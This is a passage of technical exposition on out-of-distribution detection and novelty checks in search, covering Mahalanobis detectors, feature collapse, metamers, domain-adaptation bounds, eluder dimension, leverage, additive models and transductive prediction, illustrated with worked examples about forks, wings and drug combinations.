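A more accurate density model of the embeddings can be worse at detecting new inputs. The Mahalanobis detector implies a density model with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix. Li and colleagues fitted this model to ResNet-50 embeddings of ImageNet, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted familiar images less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

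A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how this is possible. Familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring values by the true density of the familiar values gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because −2 and +2 get the same score even though +2 is far more likely to be an outlier. A model that wrongly places the mean far below 0 fits the familiar values very badly, but its AUROC is about 0.92 because it scores higher values as more likely to be outliers.

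The pattern also appeared in models of whole images. When normalising flows were trained on celebrity photographs, their AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images eventually fell as they fit the photographs better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was fairly good at detecting iNaturalist images but failed badly on Textures. It could often remove noise accurately from pictures of textures, although it had never trained on them. The proposal to shut a robot down when an autoencoder reconstructs its surroundings badly may have the same problem, since a good model may reconstruct unfamiliar things well.

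A typicality test still requires choosing which statistic to test. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the centre has an atypical length but a typical average coordinate. The point whose coordinates are all 1 has a typical length, but its average coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the expected value. The length and the average are both many-to-one representations, so each can hide an anomaly that shows up in the other.

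Li and colleagues also argue that a detector needs some merging. They imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A density model that distinguishes every breed could rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat. This is unhelpful if the aim is to detect animals other than cats and dogs, so merging the breeds would be better. But the right amount of merging depends on what one wants to detect, and they note that the amount can be hard to specify even when one knows the aim.

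### Narrow training sets and accurate classifiers

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of scene, but many practical classifiers are used on only one, such as tissue under a microscope or land from a satellite. Yang and colleagues studied eight such cases. In each, they withheld about a third of the classes and used the rest to fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The outliers came from either unseen classes in the same domain or entirely different domains.

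To measure how far the embeddings had collapsed, they used the *effective rank*, which estimates how many directions account for most of the variation. If λ̂ᵢ is the share of the variance in principal direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ log λ̂ᵢ).

The effective number of dimensions equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. In six of the eight cases, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes, although the layer had 2,048 activations. For photographs of rocks, which vary widely within each class, it was about 62 times the number of classes.

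Yang and colleagues then tried to restore some of the lost variation by also training the network to predict the part of a DINOv2 model's embedding that did not distinguish between the classes. The table shows the average share of familiar images that the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged when it caught 95% of the outliers.

| Source of the embedding | Outliers from other domains | Unseen classes from the same domain |
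|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to classify | 26% | 70% |
| ResNet-50, with the second task | 14% | 59% |
| DINOv2, without further training | 1% | 81% |

DINOv2 separated the domains almost perfectly but was the worst of the three at detecting unseen classes within a domain. An embedding can therefore detect one kind of novelty well and another poorly, so a single benchmark score doesn't show how well it will detect a third.

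The ResNet-50's collapse was incomplete, and some of the information that seemed to be missing was still faintly present. In the six cases with low effective rank, the team trained 30 networks on different divisions of the classes. In 28 of them, outliers had larger components than familiar images in the directions where the training data varied little. The Mahalanobis detector amplifies these directions, which may explain why it wrongly flagged 26% of familiar images when the outliers came from other domains, compared with 35% for plain nearest-neighbour distance.

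Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, found another case in which low-variance directions mattered. For many pretrained image models, they split the Mahalanobis distance into the contributions of separate directions. One vision transformer detected outliers best when they used only the half of the directions with the least variance. Other models needed almost all the directions or only a few, and no version of the detector was reliable across models.

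They could predict much of this variation from the geometry of the familiar embeddings. One measure combined the number of dimensions in which the embeddings spread locally with how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Its rank correlation with the detector's error was 0.85, but they chose this combination after examining many individual measures, so the correlation may be lower on new models and outliers.

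Training for higher accuracy can make outlier detection worse. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detectors and eight sets of outliers. The original training method gave 76.2% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.891. A newer method with stronger regularisation raised accuracy to 80.9% but lowered the average AUROC to 0.743. In the four networks measured, embeddings became more compressed from the original method to the newest. Compression may not fully explain the drop in AUROC, because some detectors were a poor match for some training methods, and a different detector might have recovered part of it.

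### Images that a network treats as the same

Benchmarks use outliers that somebody has already collected, but one can also search a fibre directly for other inputs that the representation maps to the same point. Jacobsen and colleagues did this in 2019 with an invertible image classifier, whose class scores and many other output numbers together determined the input image. They combined the class scores of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first.

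They called this *excessive invariance* and traced it to the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using more features once the ones it already uses predict the class. The network as a whole had lost no information, but a novelty test that used only the class scores would have missed the change.

A *model metamer* is an image made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen layer of a network responds almost exactly as it does to a given photograph. The name comes from pairs of colours that look identical to people but have different spectra. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the main study, which Feather and colleagues published in 2023. They made metamers for over a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could still recognise some of the metamers made from early layers,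 but those from late layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance (about 6%) on them. Metamers of spoken words gave the same result.

Feather and colleagues also tried several ways of making the networks' invariances more like people's. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, helped the most, but the networks' invariances still differed from people's.

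Later work suggests that much of what late layers discard is specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. Images generated to match the late layers of several networks at once could look natural and recognisable. This is one reason to check candidates in more than one representation.

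The noise-like metamers are only some of the images that a network treats as equivalent. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without following gradients. For the late layers of standard networks, it found images that other networks recognised far more often than the metamers, even though they were further from the original photograph. Which images turn up therefore depends on the search method, and a few examples of either kind don't describe a whole fibre.

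### Making two populations appear to overlap

Engineers can also train a network to merge populations deliberately. In *domain adaptation*, they have labelled examples from a source population and unlabelled examples from a target population, on which they will use the model. One common method trains an embedding in which the two populations look alike, on the assumption that a model that works for one will then work for the other. In a search, the training examples correspond to the source and the candidates to the target.

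*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a counterexample on a square with coordinates between −1 and 1. The source examples are spread evenly over the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target examples over the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half of the square and 0 in the lower half. The embedding is allowed to keep only one of the two coordinates.

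Whichever coordinate the embedding keeps, the source and target embeddings have exactly the same distribution, and a simple threshold classifies every source example correctly. That threshold is also right for every target example if the embedding keeps the vertical coordinate, but it is wrong for every one if the embedding keeps the horizontal coordinate, because the classifier has learnt that points on the left have label 1. (The formulas printed with the example attribute the failure to the vertical coordinate, which must be a misprint.) It is impossible to tell from the labelled source data and unlabelled target data which embedding will work on the target. In the original square, the two populations overlap only at the edges of the quarters, so their perfect overlap in the embedding is entirely due to the lost coordinate.

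In general, a scorer whose only input is the embedding learns one value for all inputs that share an embedding, which is the average of their true values weighted by how often each occurs in training. Suppose forks with a true value of 10 share an embedding with six-tined forks whose true value is 0, and one in 100 training examples with that embedding has six tines. The best estimate is then 9.9. If a search proposes only six-tined forks, their embeddings match the training data exactly, but every score is 9.9 too high.

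Johansson and colleagues prove a bound that separates this error from the others:

target error ≤ reweighted source error + M × (lack of overlap) + η.

The first term is the error on source examples, reweighted to match how often their embeddings occur in the target. M is the largest possible loss for one object, and the lack of overlap measures how much of the target falls where source embeddings are rare. We can estimate both terms from the available data. The last term, η, is the extra error due to the same point in the embedding representing a different mixture of objects in the target than in the source. Estimating η requires target labels, which in a search are the candidates' true objective values.

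If φ is invertible, η is zero, but φ can't create overlap between populations that had none. A many-to-one φ can make new candidates look familiar, but this introduces an error that nobody can measure from the available data. They conjecture that η tends to be smaller when φ is closer to invertible, and suggest training the network to reconstruct its inputs from their embeddings.

Discarding information can still be the right choice. In a standard benchmark, a model is trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits printed over colour photographs. The two kinds of image don't overlap, yet models trained only on the plain digits were right more than 55% of the time, and methods that also used unlabelled images of the second kind exceeded 80%. Because we already know how to read digits, we can be confident that the background is irrelevant to which digit is shown, and that merging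 images that differ only in their background does no harm.

### Preserving distances

If training merges objects that should stay apart, one remedy is to prevent the network from bringing them too close together. Let d_X be a distance between inputs. The *bi-Lipschitz* condition requires constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ such that, for all x and x′,

L₁ d_X(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d_X(x, x′).

The upper bound makes the embedding smooth, so a small change in an input can't move its embedded point far. The lower bound prevents two different inputs from sharing a point, so every fibre contains just one object.

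*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) uses this idea in SNGP, a method that combines an embedding that should preserve distances with a last layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The network consists of residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation limits the weights so that g stretches distances by a factor of at most c. If c is below 1, the whole layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

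These limits loosen quickly as layers accumulate. With c = 0.5, ten layers can shrink one distance to about a thousandth and stretch another by a factor of 58. Distinct inputs still map to distinct points, but some may end up close enough for noise to hide the difference.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explain why a similar method fails without the constraint. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain further from its training examples, on top of a neural network and trains both together. They use the term *feature collapse* for what happens when the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the embeddings of familiar ones, so that the Gaussian process is confident about both.

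The training objective encourages this because it includes a penalty, log |K + σ²I|, where K contains the similarities between training embeddings and σ² is the noise variance. With two training examples and σ² = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 if the embeddings are completely dissimilar and −3.9 if they coincide. As long as the predictions stay accurate, training can lower the penalty by moving embeddings closer together, and the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs may end up among them.

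The experiment used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the outliers. One version of deep kernel learning had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. Another improved from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the unconstrained networks were VGG-19s and the constrained ones were Wide ResNets, so some of the improvement may be due to the architecture.

The constraint may not work for the reason usually given. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), the bi-Lipschitz explanation doesn't apply to the networks used in practice, because their downsampling layers discard part of the input. The network in the experiment by van Amersfoort and colleagues turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 numbers, so it can't keep all inputs apart. Most researchers also find that detection works better with a weaker limit than the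 theory requires. The good results therefore show only that these networks merged fewer of the outliers that researchers tested, not that the fibres are gone.

Even if the condition held exactly, it would preserve whatever distance d_X someone had chosen. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a suitable distance can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data, and that with spectral normalisation, d_X is in practice the Euclidean distance. For an image, this is the distance between pixel values.

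Suppose a picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and adding a sixth tine to a fork changes 30 of them by 0.5. The new picture is 2.7 units from the original. Brightening every value by 0.1 moves the picture 5.5 units, so the lower bound guarantees about twice as much separation for the change in lighting as for the extra tine. A network that satisfies the condition can still shrink the difference in tines much more than the difference in brightness.

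The SNGP paper responds that the condition usually preserves a semantically meaningful distance rather than the distance between pixels. That may often be true of trained networks, but it doesn't follow from spectral normalisation, which only limits how much the network changes distances between its inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, leaves d_X general, so the user still has to supply a suitable distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves call distance in the input space "less meaningful" for images, which is why deep kernel learning uses a network.

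The method is still in use. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026), for example, uses spectral normalisation to avoid overconfident predictions on new data. This is a sensible precaution when the size of a difference in the input is roughly proportional to how much it matters. The wing designers could reasonably hope that this was true of their eight physical variables, but in an image, adding a sixth tine can change the pixels less than a brighter lamp does.

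## Novelty relative to what the objective depends on

Whether a sixth tine matters depends on what the scorer has to predict, so a definition of novelty could start from that objective. We don't know the true objective, but we may be able to specify the set of functions we regard as possible, called the *function class* F. The training examples rule out some of these functions. A candidate is *covered* if all the remaining functions give it nearly the same value, however odd it looks otherwise.

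Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, turn this idea into a number. Let f̂ be the function in F that best fits the training examples. Let Fₙ contain every function in F whose squared differences from f̂, summed over the n examples, come to at most β, where β is large enough to allow for noise. The largest disagreement at x is then

w(x) = max [f(x) − g(x)], over all f and g in Fₙ.

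Suppose every fork is 30 mm wide, a three-tined fork picks up 10 peas and a five-tined one picks up 14, with no noise. If F contains only linear functions of the tine count, a six-tined fork must pick up 16. If F contains only linear functions of the width per tine, it must pick up 15. In both cases w is 0. If F contains all sums of the two kinds of function, functions in F can fit both examples and predict any number of peas for the six-tined fork, so w has no limit.

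If the scorer s and the true objective f both belong to Fₙ, then |s(x) − f(x)| ≤ w(x). We can therefore use w as the novelty measure ν, and a search with threshold τ will end at a candidate whose objective value is within 2τ of the best that passed. This guarantee rests on the explicit assumption that F contains f. Distances and densities offer no such guarantee without a further assumption about the objective.

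Redescribing the forks doesn't change w as long as F contains the same functions. But people usually specify a class of functions by a formula, such as "linear in the listed features", and the same formula gives different functions when the features change. The size of F also matters. If F contains every possible function, w is unlimited away from the training examples, and if F contains only one function, w is 0 everywhere.

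### How many surprises a class allows

In some function classes, a few well-chosen examples determine nearly all of a function's other values, while in others, example after example can be unpredictable from the ones before it. Russo and Van Roy compare this to how long a politician can hide her position from reporters if she must keep telling them things that don't follow from what she has already said.

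Formally, a candidate x is *ε-dependent* on x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and g in F with

√(Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε

also satisfy f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε. Otherwise x is *ε-independent* of them. The *eluder dimension* of F at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every candidate is ε′-independent of the ones before it, for some ε′ ≥ ε. For linear functions of d features, it grows no faster than d log(1/ε).

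The eluder dimension can be far larger than the usual measures of how hard a class is to learn. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 molecules binds to a protein, and F contains one function for each possibility. Predicting "no" every time is right for 99.9% of the molecules, and the VC dimension, which governs how many examples a learner needs to predict well on average, is only 1. But each failed test eliminates only one molecule, so the eluder dimension is 999. (Russo and Van Roy give 1,000, the number of candidates, although the last one follows by elimination.) After 500 failures, w is still 1 for every untested molecule, which is right for a search because any of them could be the one that binds.

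According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, a unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron can output 0 everywhere on a sphere except in a small cap. A high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many caps that barely overlap, and any of them could contain the input with the largest output. The same text notes that the eluder dimension can overstate how hard a class is to learn, since a different algorithm learns this one more efficiently than the dimension suggests.

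The eluder dimension describes the class as a whole. It limits how often a search can select a candidate with large w, if the search measures each candidate it selects. An offline search takes no new measurements, so it has to rely on w(x) given the examples it already has.

### The linear case

For a linear scorer, s(x) = θ·x, there is a formula for w. Let

Φ = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where λ is the strength of the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. If we count the penalty as part of the fit, the weights that fit well enough form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, and the value at x can differ from the best estimate by at most √β × u(x), where

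u(x) = √(xᵀΦ⁻¹x).

The disagreement w(x) is twice that amount. Statisticians call u² the *leverage* of x.

Take 100 training examples with two features. The first feature is +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half, and the second is always 0. With λ = 1, Φ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Candidate | Distance from the data's centre | Distance to the nearest example | Uncertainty, u |
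|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | √(9/101) = 0.30 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | √(1/1) = 1.00 |

The second candidate is closer to the data by either measure, yet more than three times as uncertain. The first candidate would be equally uncertain only if it were at about (10, 0). With 10,000 examples of the same kind, the first candidate's uncertainty falls to 0.03, while that of (0, 1) stays at 1.00 because the examples provide no information about the second weight.

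The value 1.00 comes entirely from the regularisation penalty. Without the penalty, the uncertainty of (0, 1) would be infinite. Russo and Van Roy avoid this by having their algorithm first try enough different actions to cover every direction. With the penalty, the value depends on units, so recording the second feature in units a tenth as large would raise it to 10.

In directions that the examples cover, leverage without a penalty stays the same after any invertible linear change of features, because the set of linear functions doesn't change. If these functions include a constant term, leverage depends only on the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data. This justifies using the Mahalanobis distance when the objective is linear, though it lacked a justification as a general measure of similarity. If such an objective might depend on a direction in which the examples hardly vary,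 that direction should get a large weight, because the examples provide little information about how the objective depends on it.

The ranking in the table holds only for this class. Suppose we also allow a constant and the square of the first feature. That square is 1 for every training example, so we can't separate its effect from the constant's using the training data. The uncertainty of (3, 0) then rises from 0.30 to 5.7, while that of (0, 1) rises only to 1.2, so their order reverses even though the data are the same.

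### Bounds on the slope

Few real objectives are exactly linear. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, propose the weaker assumption that the objective's slope in each direction everywhere stays within the range it takes in the region with data. A version for higher derivatives works the same way.

Suppose engineers have measured a wing's drag for spans from 5 to 10 metres, and each extra metre in that range adds between 1 and 3 units of drag. If the drag at 10 metres is 20 units and continues to rise at a rate within that range, the drag at 12 metres must be between 22 and 26. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that agrees with the data and satisfies this assumption about its rate of change lies between such bounds. The bounds meet wherever there are data and separate elsewhere, so they can be used to score how far a prediction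 extrapolates. This method avoids having to estimate the support of the data, which is hard in many dimensions.

Unlike a distance, the gap depends on how the objective behaves. If drag rose by exactly 2 units per metre throughout the data, the gap would be zero for a wing of any span. But the assumption is about the region without data. If wings start to flutter at a span of 11 metres, the assumption fails there, and measurements up to 10 metres may not reveal this.

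### When effects add

A different kind of assumption allows any curve in each feature but restricts how features combine. Suppose we know the value of the objective at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and want its value at (1, 1). If the objective is a sum of one function for each feature, then

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0),

so every additive function that fits the three examples gives the same answer. If we also allow an interaction term c·x₁x₂, the term is zero at all three examples. They therefore say nothing about c, and f(1, 1) could be anything.

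Additivity reduces the number of measurements needed, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 yes-or-no features, 21 values determine an additive function over all 1,048,576 combinations. But errors accumulate. If each of the 21 measurements has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction for the object with all 20 features has an error with a standard deviation of about 19.5, mostly because the formula subtracts the baseline value 19 times. Measuring the baseline very precisely would reduce this to about 4.5.

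Whether effects add depends on the representation. The factory described earlier normally makes steel forks with four tines and wooden forks with three. Suppose a three-tined steel fork picks up 10 peas, a four-tined steel fork 12 and a three-tined wooden fork 7. If the effects of material and tine count add, the fourth tine adds 2 peas, so a four-tined wooden fork picks up 9. The factory's catalogue instead lists the material and whether the tine count is normal for it. If the effects of these two features add, an abnormal tine count reduces the number of peas by 2, so the four-tined wooden fork picks up 5. Both additive classes fit the data perfectly, and both have w = 0 for the new fork.

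Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study additive functions, in which each term may be an arbitrary function of one feature or a group of features. They prove that these models can extrapolate to new combinations of features if each feature's own distribution changes little and the covariance of the features is well-conditioned. The second condition means, roughly, that no features are so strongly correlated that the data can't separate their contributions. Even two-layer neural networks have no such guarantee outside the support of the training data without further assumptions.

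As *Engression* (2023) points out, Dong and Ma's result concerns average performance on the new distribution. That isn't enough for a search, which selects the candidates whose errors make them look best. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) adds that an additive predictor tolerates larger shifts in a feature whose effect comes from a simple class of functions than in one whose effect comes from a complicated class. The predictor might therefore stay accurate after a large change in weight, if weight has a linear effect, but not after a comparable change in shape, if shape has a complicated one.

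The effects of drugs often don't add when the drugs are combined. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) try to predict responses to combinations of features from training data in which only one feature is active at a time, such as responses to single drugs. They use the spread of the responses as well as the average.

Suppose the average response is 1 without treatment, 2 with drug A and 3 with drug B. The averages can't show whether the effects add, which would give 4 for both drugs together, or multiply, which would give 6. But if the random variation between patients acts at the same point as the drugs, before the process that multiplies their effects, patients on drug A will vary twice as much as untreated patients. If the variation is added to the final response instead, the spread will be the same in both groups.

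Šola and colleagues show that, within their class of models, the distributions of responses to single drugs determine the distribution for every combination of the observed doses. The result requires that the noise enters before the nonlinear step and that more noise always moves the interaction part of the response in the same direction. Their neural-network implementation doesn't enforce all the assumptions. They recommend using held-out combinations to judge the number of interaction terms, because it is hard to tell from single-drug data whether that number matters.

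### Predicting from differences

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu et al., 2023) showed that, under certain conditions, one can also rewrite a prediction for new values outside the support as a prediction for a new combination of familiar parts. In this *transductive* approach, the model predicts an object's value from a training example, called the anchor, and the difference between the object and the anchor. The anchor and the difference can both be familiar even when the object is far outside the training data.

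Suppose a model learns y = x² from the whole numbers 0 to 10 and has to predict y for 11. It can use 10 as the anchor and a step of 1. The training data include 10 as an anchor for other steps, and steps of 1 from other anchors. Writing the step as Δ, we have

(x + Δ)² = x²·1 + 2x·Δ + 1·Δ²,

which is a sum of three products, each of a function of the anchor and a function of the step. Any sum of three such products that is right for every pair of training points, with steps in both directions, must give 121 for x = 11. A function that follows x² up to 10 and then levels off fits the training data just as well, but doesn't have this form. Similarly, sin(x + Δ) is a sum of only two products, while the degree-9 polynomial that imitates the sine needs ten, so a strict limit on the number of products would favour the sine.

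In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 12 datasets of solid materials and four of molecules. They withheld the 5% with the highest property values, so "out-of-distribution" here refers to the property value, not the material. The precision figures give the share of a method's top picks that were among the best, adjusted for how rare such materials are.

| Property | Error, best other method | Error, transductive | Precision, best other method | Precision, transductive |
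|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (Materials Project) | 57.8 GPa | 45.8 GPa | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Shear modulus (Materials Project) | 65.3 GPa | 63.2 GPa | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Elastic anisotropy (Materials Project) | 60.0 | 59.8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Band gap (AFLOW) | 1.47 eV | 1.51 eV | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Hydration energy of molecules (FreeSolv) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The transductive method had the lowest average error on 10 of the 12 solids datasets and on all four sets of molecules, though some of the differences were smaller than the statistical uncertainty. These are real gains in a hard setting, but the method's precision was above 0.5 in only a few cases, so most of its top picks were still wrong on most of the datasets.

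To predict the bulk modulus, a measure of stiffness, of a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium, the model used a compound of bismuth, holmium and palladium as its anchor. The difference between these two compounds resembled the difference between two training materials, one with thorium in place of uranium and the other with dysprosium in place of holmium. The differences were similar because the team described materials by the properties of their elements, and the similarity would have been lost with one-hot codes.

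The method picks the anchor whose difference from the candidate best matches a difference in the training data. A best match always exists, even if it is poor, so the method produces a prediction for any candidate. A search would need a separate limit on how poor the match may be.

### Features that always move together

A small class can make w small by leaving out the feature that a candidate changes. Suppose a factory allows 7 mm of width per tine, so its forks with three, four and five tines are 21, 28 and 35 mm wide. They pick up 10, 12 and 14 peas. A search then returns a candidate fork with six tines that is only 28 mm wide.

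The new fork will pick up 16 peas if only the number of tines matters, and 12, like any other fork 28 mm wide, if only the width matters. A class that allows for both effects contains functions that predict 12, 16 or any other number, so w is unlimited and the fork fails the test. A class that uses only the width predicts 12 with w = 0, so the fork passes. This class treats the fork as identical to a four-tined one of the same width, just as an embedding does when it puts both in the same fibre.

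Leverage shows the same effect. Suppose two features are equal in all 100 training examples, half of them at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), with λ = 1. The candidate (1, −1), where the features differ, has an uncertainty of 1.41. If we delete the second feature, the uncertainty falls to 0.10. The training data give no reason to keep that feature, since it never improved a prediction. A search for candidates with low uncertainty would therefore seem to do better after we deleted the information that made this candidate uncertain.

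D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that this problem is common in practice. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy on distorted images, such as pixelated ones, varied much more. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina likewise differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

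One of their simpler examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the rate at which an infected person infects others and how long they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at a rate that depends only on the infection rate minus the recovery rate. A rate of 0.3 new infections a day with 10 days of infectiousness gives the same early growth, 20% a day, as 0.6 with 2.5 days. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 6% in the second. Both possibilities belong to the class, so w would show that the early data don't settle the size of the peak.

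Neural networks have the opposite problem, because a network large enough to memorise its training set can usually memorise one more example with any target value. If F contains every function such a network can represent, w is huge at almost every new input, including ordinary ones that the trained network would predict accurately. A useful test has to favour some fitting functions over others, such as smoother ones or those that ordinary training tends to find. Training several networks with different seeds samples from the latter, though the networks may all be wrong in the same way on some inputs.

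### The area of applicability

Ecologists and geographers also use a practical method to try to connect novelty to what the objective depends on. They often fit a model to field measurements, such as soil carbon, from a few hundred sites, then use it to map a whole continent from climate and satellite data. Some of the continent is unlike any of the sites, so Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, propose marking off an *area of applicability*, outside which the map shouldn't be trusted.

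They standardise each feature and multiply it by its importance in the fitted model. The novelty of a place is its distance to the nearest training site in these weighted features, divided by the average distance between training sites. To choose the threshold, they use cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the sites and tests a model fitted to the rest. They calculate how far each site is from the sites in the other groups and take the largest such distance, ignoring outliers. Where novelty is below this threshold, the average error should be similar to the cross-validation error, though individual places can still have much larger errors.

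The importance weights prevent features that the model ignores from affecting the distance. For example, a soil carbon map won't exclude half a continent because of an irrelevant satellite channel. But the weights only measure how much the fitted model relies on each feature, and the model can only learn to use features that varied informatively in training.

In the linear case with 100 examples, the method gives the second feature zero importance because that feature never varied. The candidate (0, 1) is then at distance 1 from the nearest example, and (3, 0) is at distance 2. This reverses the order by leverage, where (0, 1) was the more doubtful. For the factory forks, a model that uses only the width would put the six-tined fork at distance zero from the four-tined one.

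Equal weights would catch both of those candidates, but would also bring back the irrelevant satellite channel. A feature can have zero importance either because the objective doesn't depend on it or because the data don't show whether it does. The importance score is the same in both cases, but leverage differs. It is high for a change in a feature that never varied in the data, and low for a change in one that varied widely and proved irrelevant.

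### Defining novelty by whether the model is right

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, go further and remark that an input is effectively in-distribution only if the model can classify it correctly. Novelty then depends on both the model and the task. A six-tined fork would be in-distribution for a network that classifies it as a fork, while even an ordinary fork would be out-of-distribution if the network classified it as a spoon.

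Taken literally, this remark comes close to using the scorer's own error as ν, which requires knowing the true objective. It also counts inputs that the scorer gets right by luck as in-distribution. Using a function class avoids both problems but requires an assumption about the objective. Seleznova and colleagues use a different formal definition, under which an input is certainly OOD if it lies outside the support. Either definition can count an input as OOD when the other doesn't.

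Their detector is nonetheless related to w. It describes an input x by its tangent features h(x), the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. A small change δ in the weights changes the output by about δ·h(x). If h(x) is a linear combination of the training examples' gradients, any weight change that preserves the outputs for those examples also preserves the output for x. If h(x) has a component outside their span, some weight change alters the output for x without affecting the outputs for the training examples, at least to first order. A test for that component is therefore a test of coverage for the class of functions near the trained network.

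The gradients have as many entries as the network has weights, so almost any new input has some component outside the span of a finite training set. Seleznova and colleagues therefore keep only a few directions, based on the average gradient of each class, and measure what share of an input's gradient lies in them. They prove that an input is outside the support of the training distribution if its features have a component outside the span of the features for that whole distribution, provided that the features are continuous at that input. But an input can be outside the support without having such a component. If the training features span the entire space, no input has one and the test can't detect anything, so the result depends on the choice of h.

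GradPCA had the best average performance across six image benchmarks and was nearly always among the top three methods. On one benchmark with a pretrained network, however, its average AUROC was 0.940, compared with 0.954 for a method that applied a similar analysis to the network's activations.

These benchmarks make the two definitions of OOD look more alike than they are. Most of the outlier images show nothing on the classifier's list of labels, so an image outside the support is usually also one the classifier must get wrong. But every wing has a drag, so a model that predicts drag can be accurate even on a wing unlike any in the training data. A detector that is very good at spotting outlier images may still reject that wing.

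## What search does to a check made in one representation

A search picks candidates because they score well, so they differ from the training data in ways that depend on which features the scorer uses and which the check uses.

### What the scorer uses and what the check uses

Suppose the scorer and the check use the same embedding, as when the check is a Mahalanobis distance in the scorer's last layer. All objects in a fibre then have the same score and novelty, so a search gains nothing by moving within the fibre. If the search only draws candidates from the training source and picks among them by their embeddings, it also leaves the mixture within each fibre unchanged. In the earlier example, one in 100 training forks with a certain embedding had six tines, so one in 100 winners with that embedding would too, and the score of 9.9 would be right on average.

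Other searches build a candidate through many small changes, and nothing constrains the discarded features. If each step randomly changes such a feature by about a tenth of its standard deviation in the training data, then after 1,000 steps the feature will typically be about 3 standard deviations from where it started. If the true objective depends on that feature, neither the score nor the check will show that the candidate has become worse.

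The problem is worse when the scorer uses a feature that the check leaves out. In the earlier example of forks with 7 mm of width per tine, a four-tined fork is 28 mm wide and picks up 12 peas. Suppose the scorer has learnt that each tine adds 2 peas, while the check compares only widths. A fork 28 mm wide with 20 tines passes the check, and the scorer predicts 44 peas, although each tine has only 1.4 mm of width. Search adds tines rather than varying their number at random, because every extra tine raises the score. Tightening the limit on width makes no difference, because this fork is exactly as wide as the four-tined one.

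Now suppose the scorer uses only the width and the check also counts tines. Forks 28 mm wide with four and six tines both score 12, and the check rejects the one with six. This rejection does the search little harm, because it can return the four-tined fork instead. A check can therefore be useful even if its extra features never improved predictions on the training data, which may be why the scorer dropped them. But a check on many features may reject candidates for irrelevant differences, and an unweighted distance becomes less sensitive to each feature as others are added.

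A general-purpose embedding usually has some features that the scorer lacks and is missing some that the scorer uses. A check based on the embedding can catch drift in the extra features, but the search can still exploit the missing ones.

### Picking the best of 1,000

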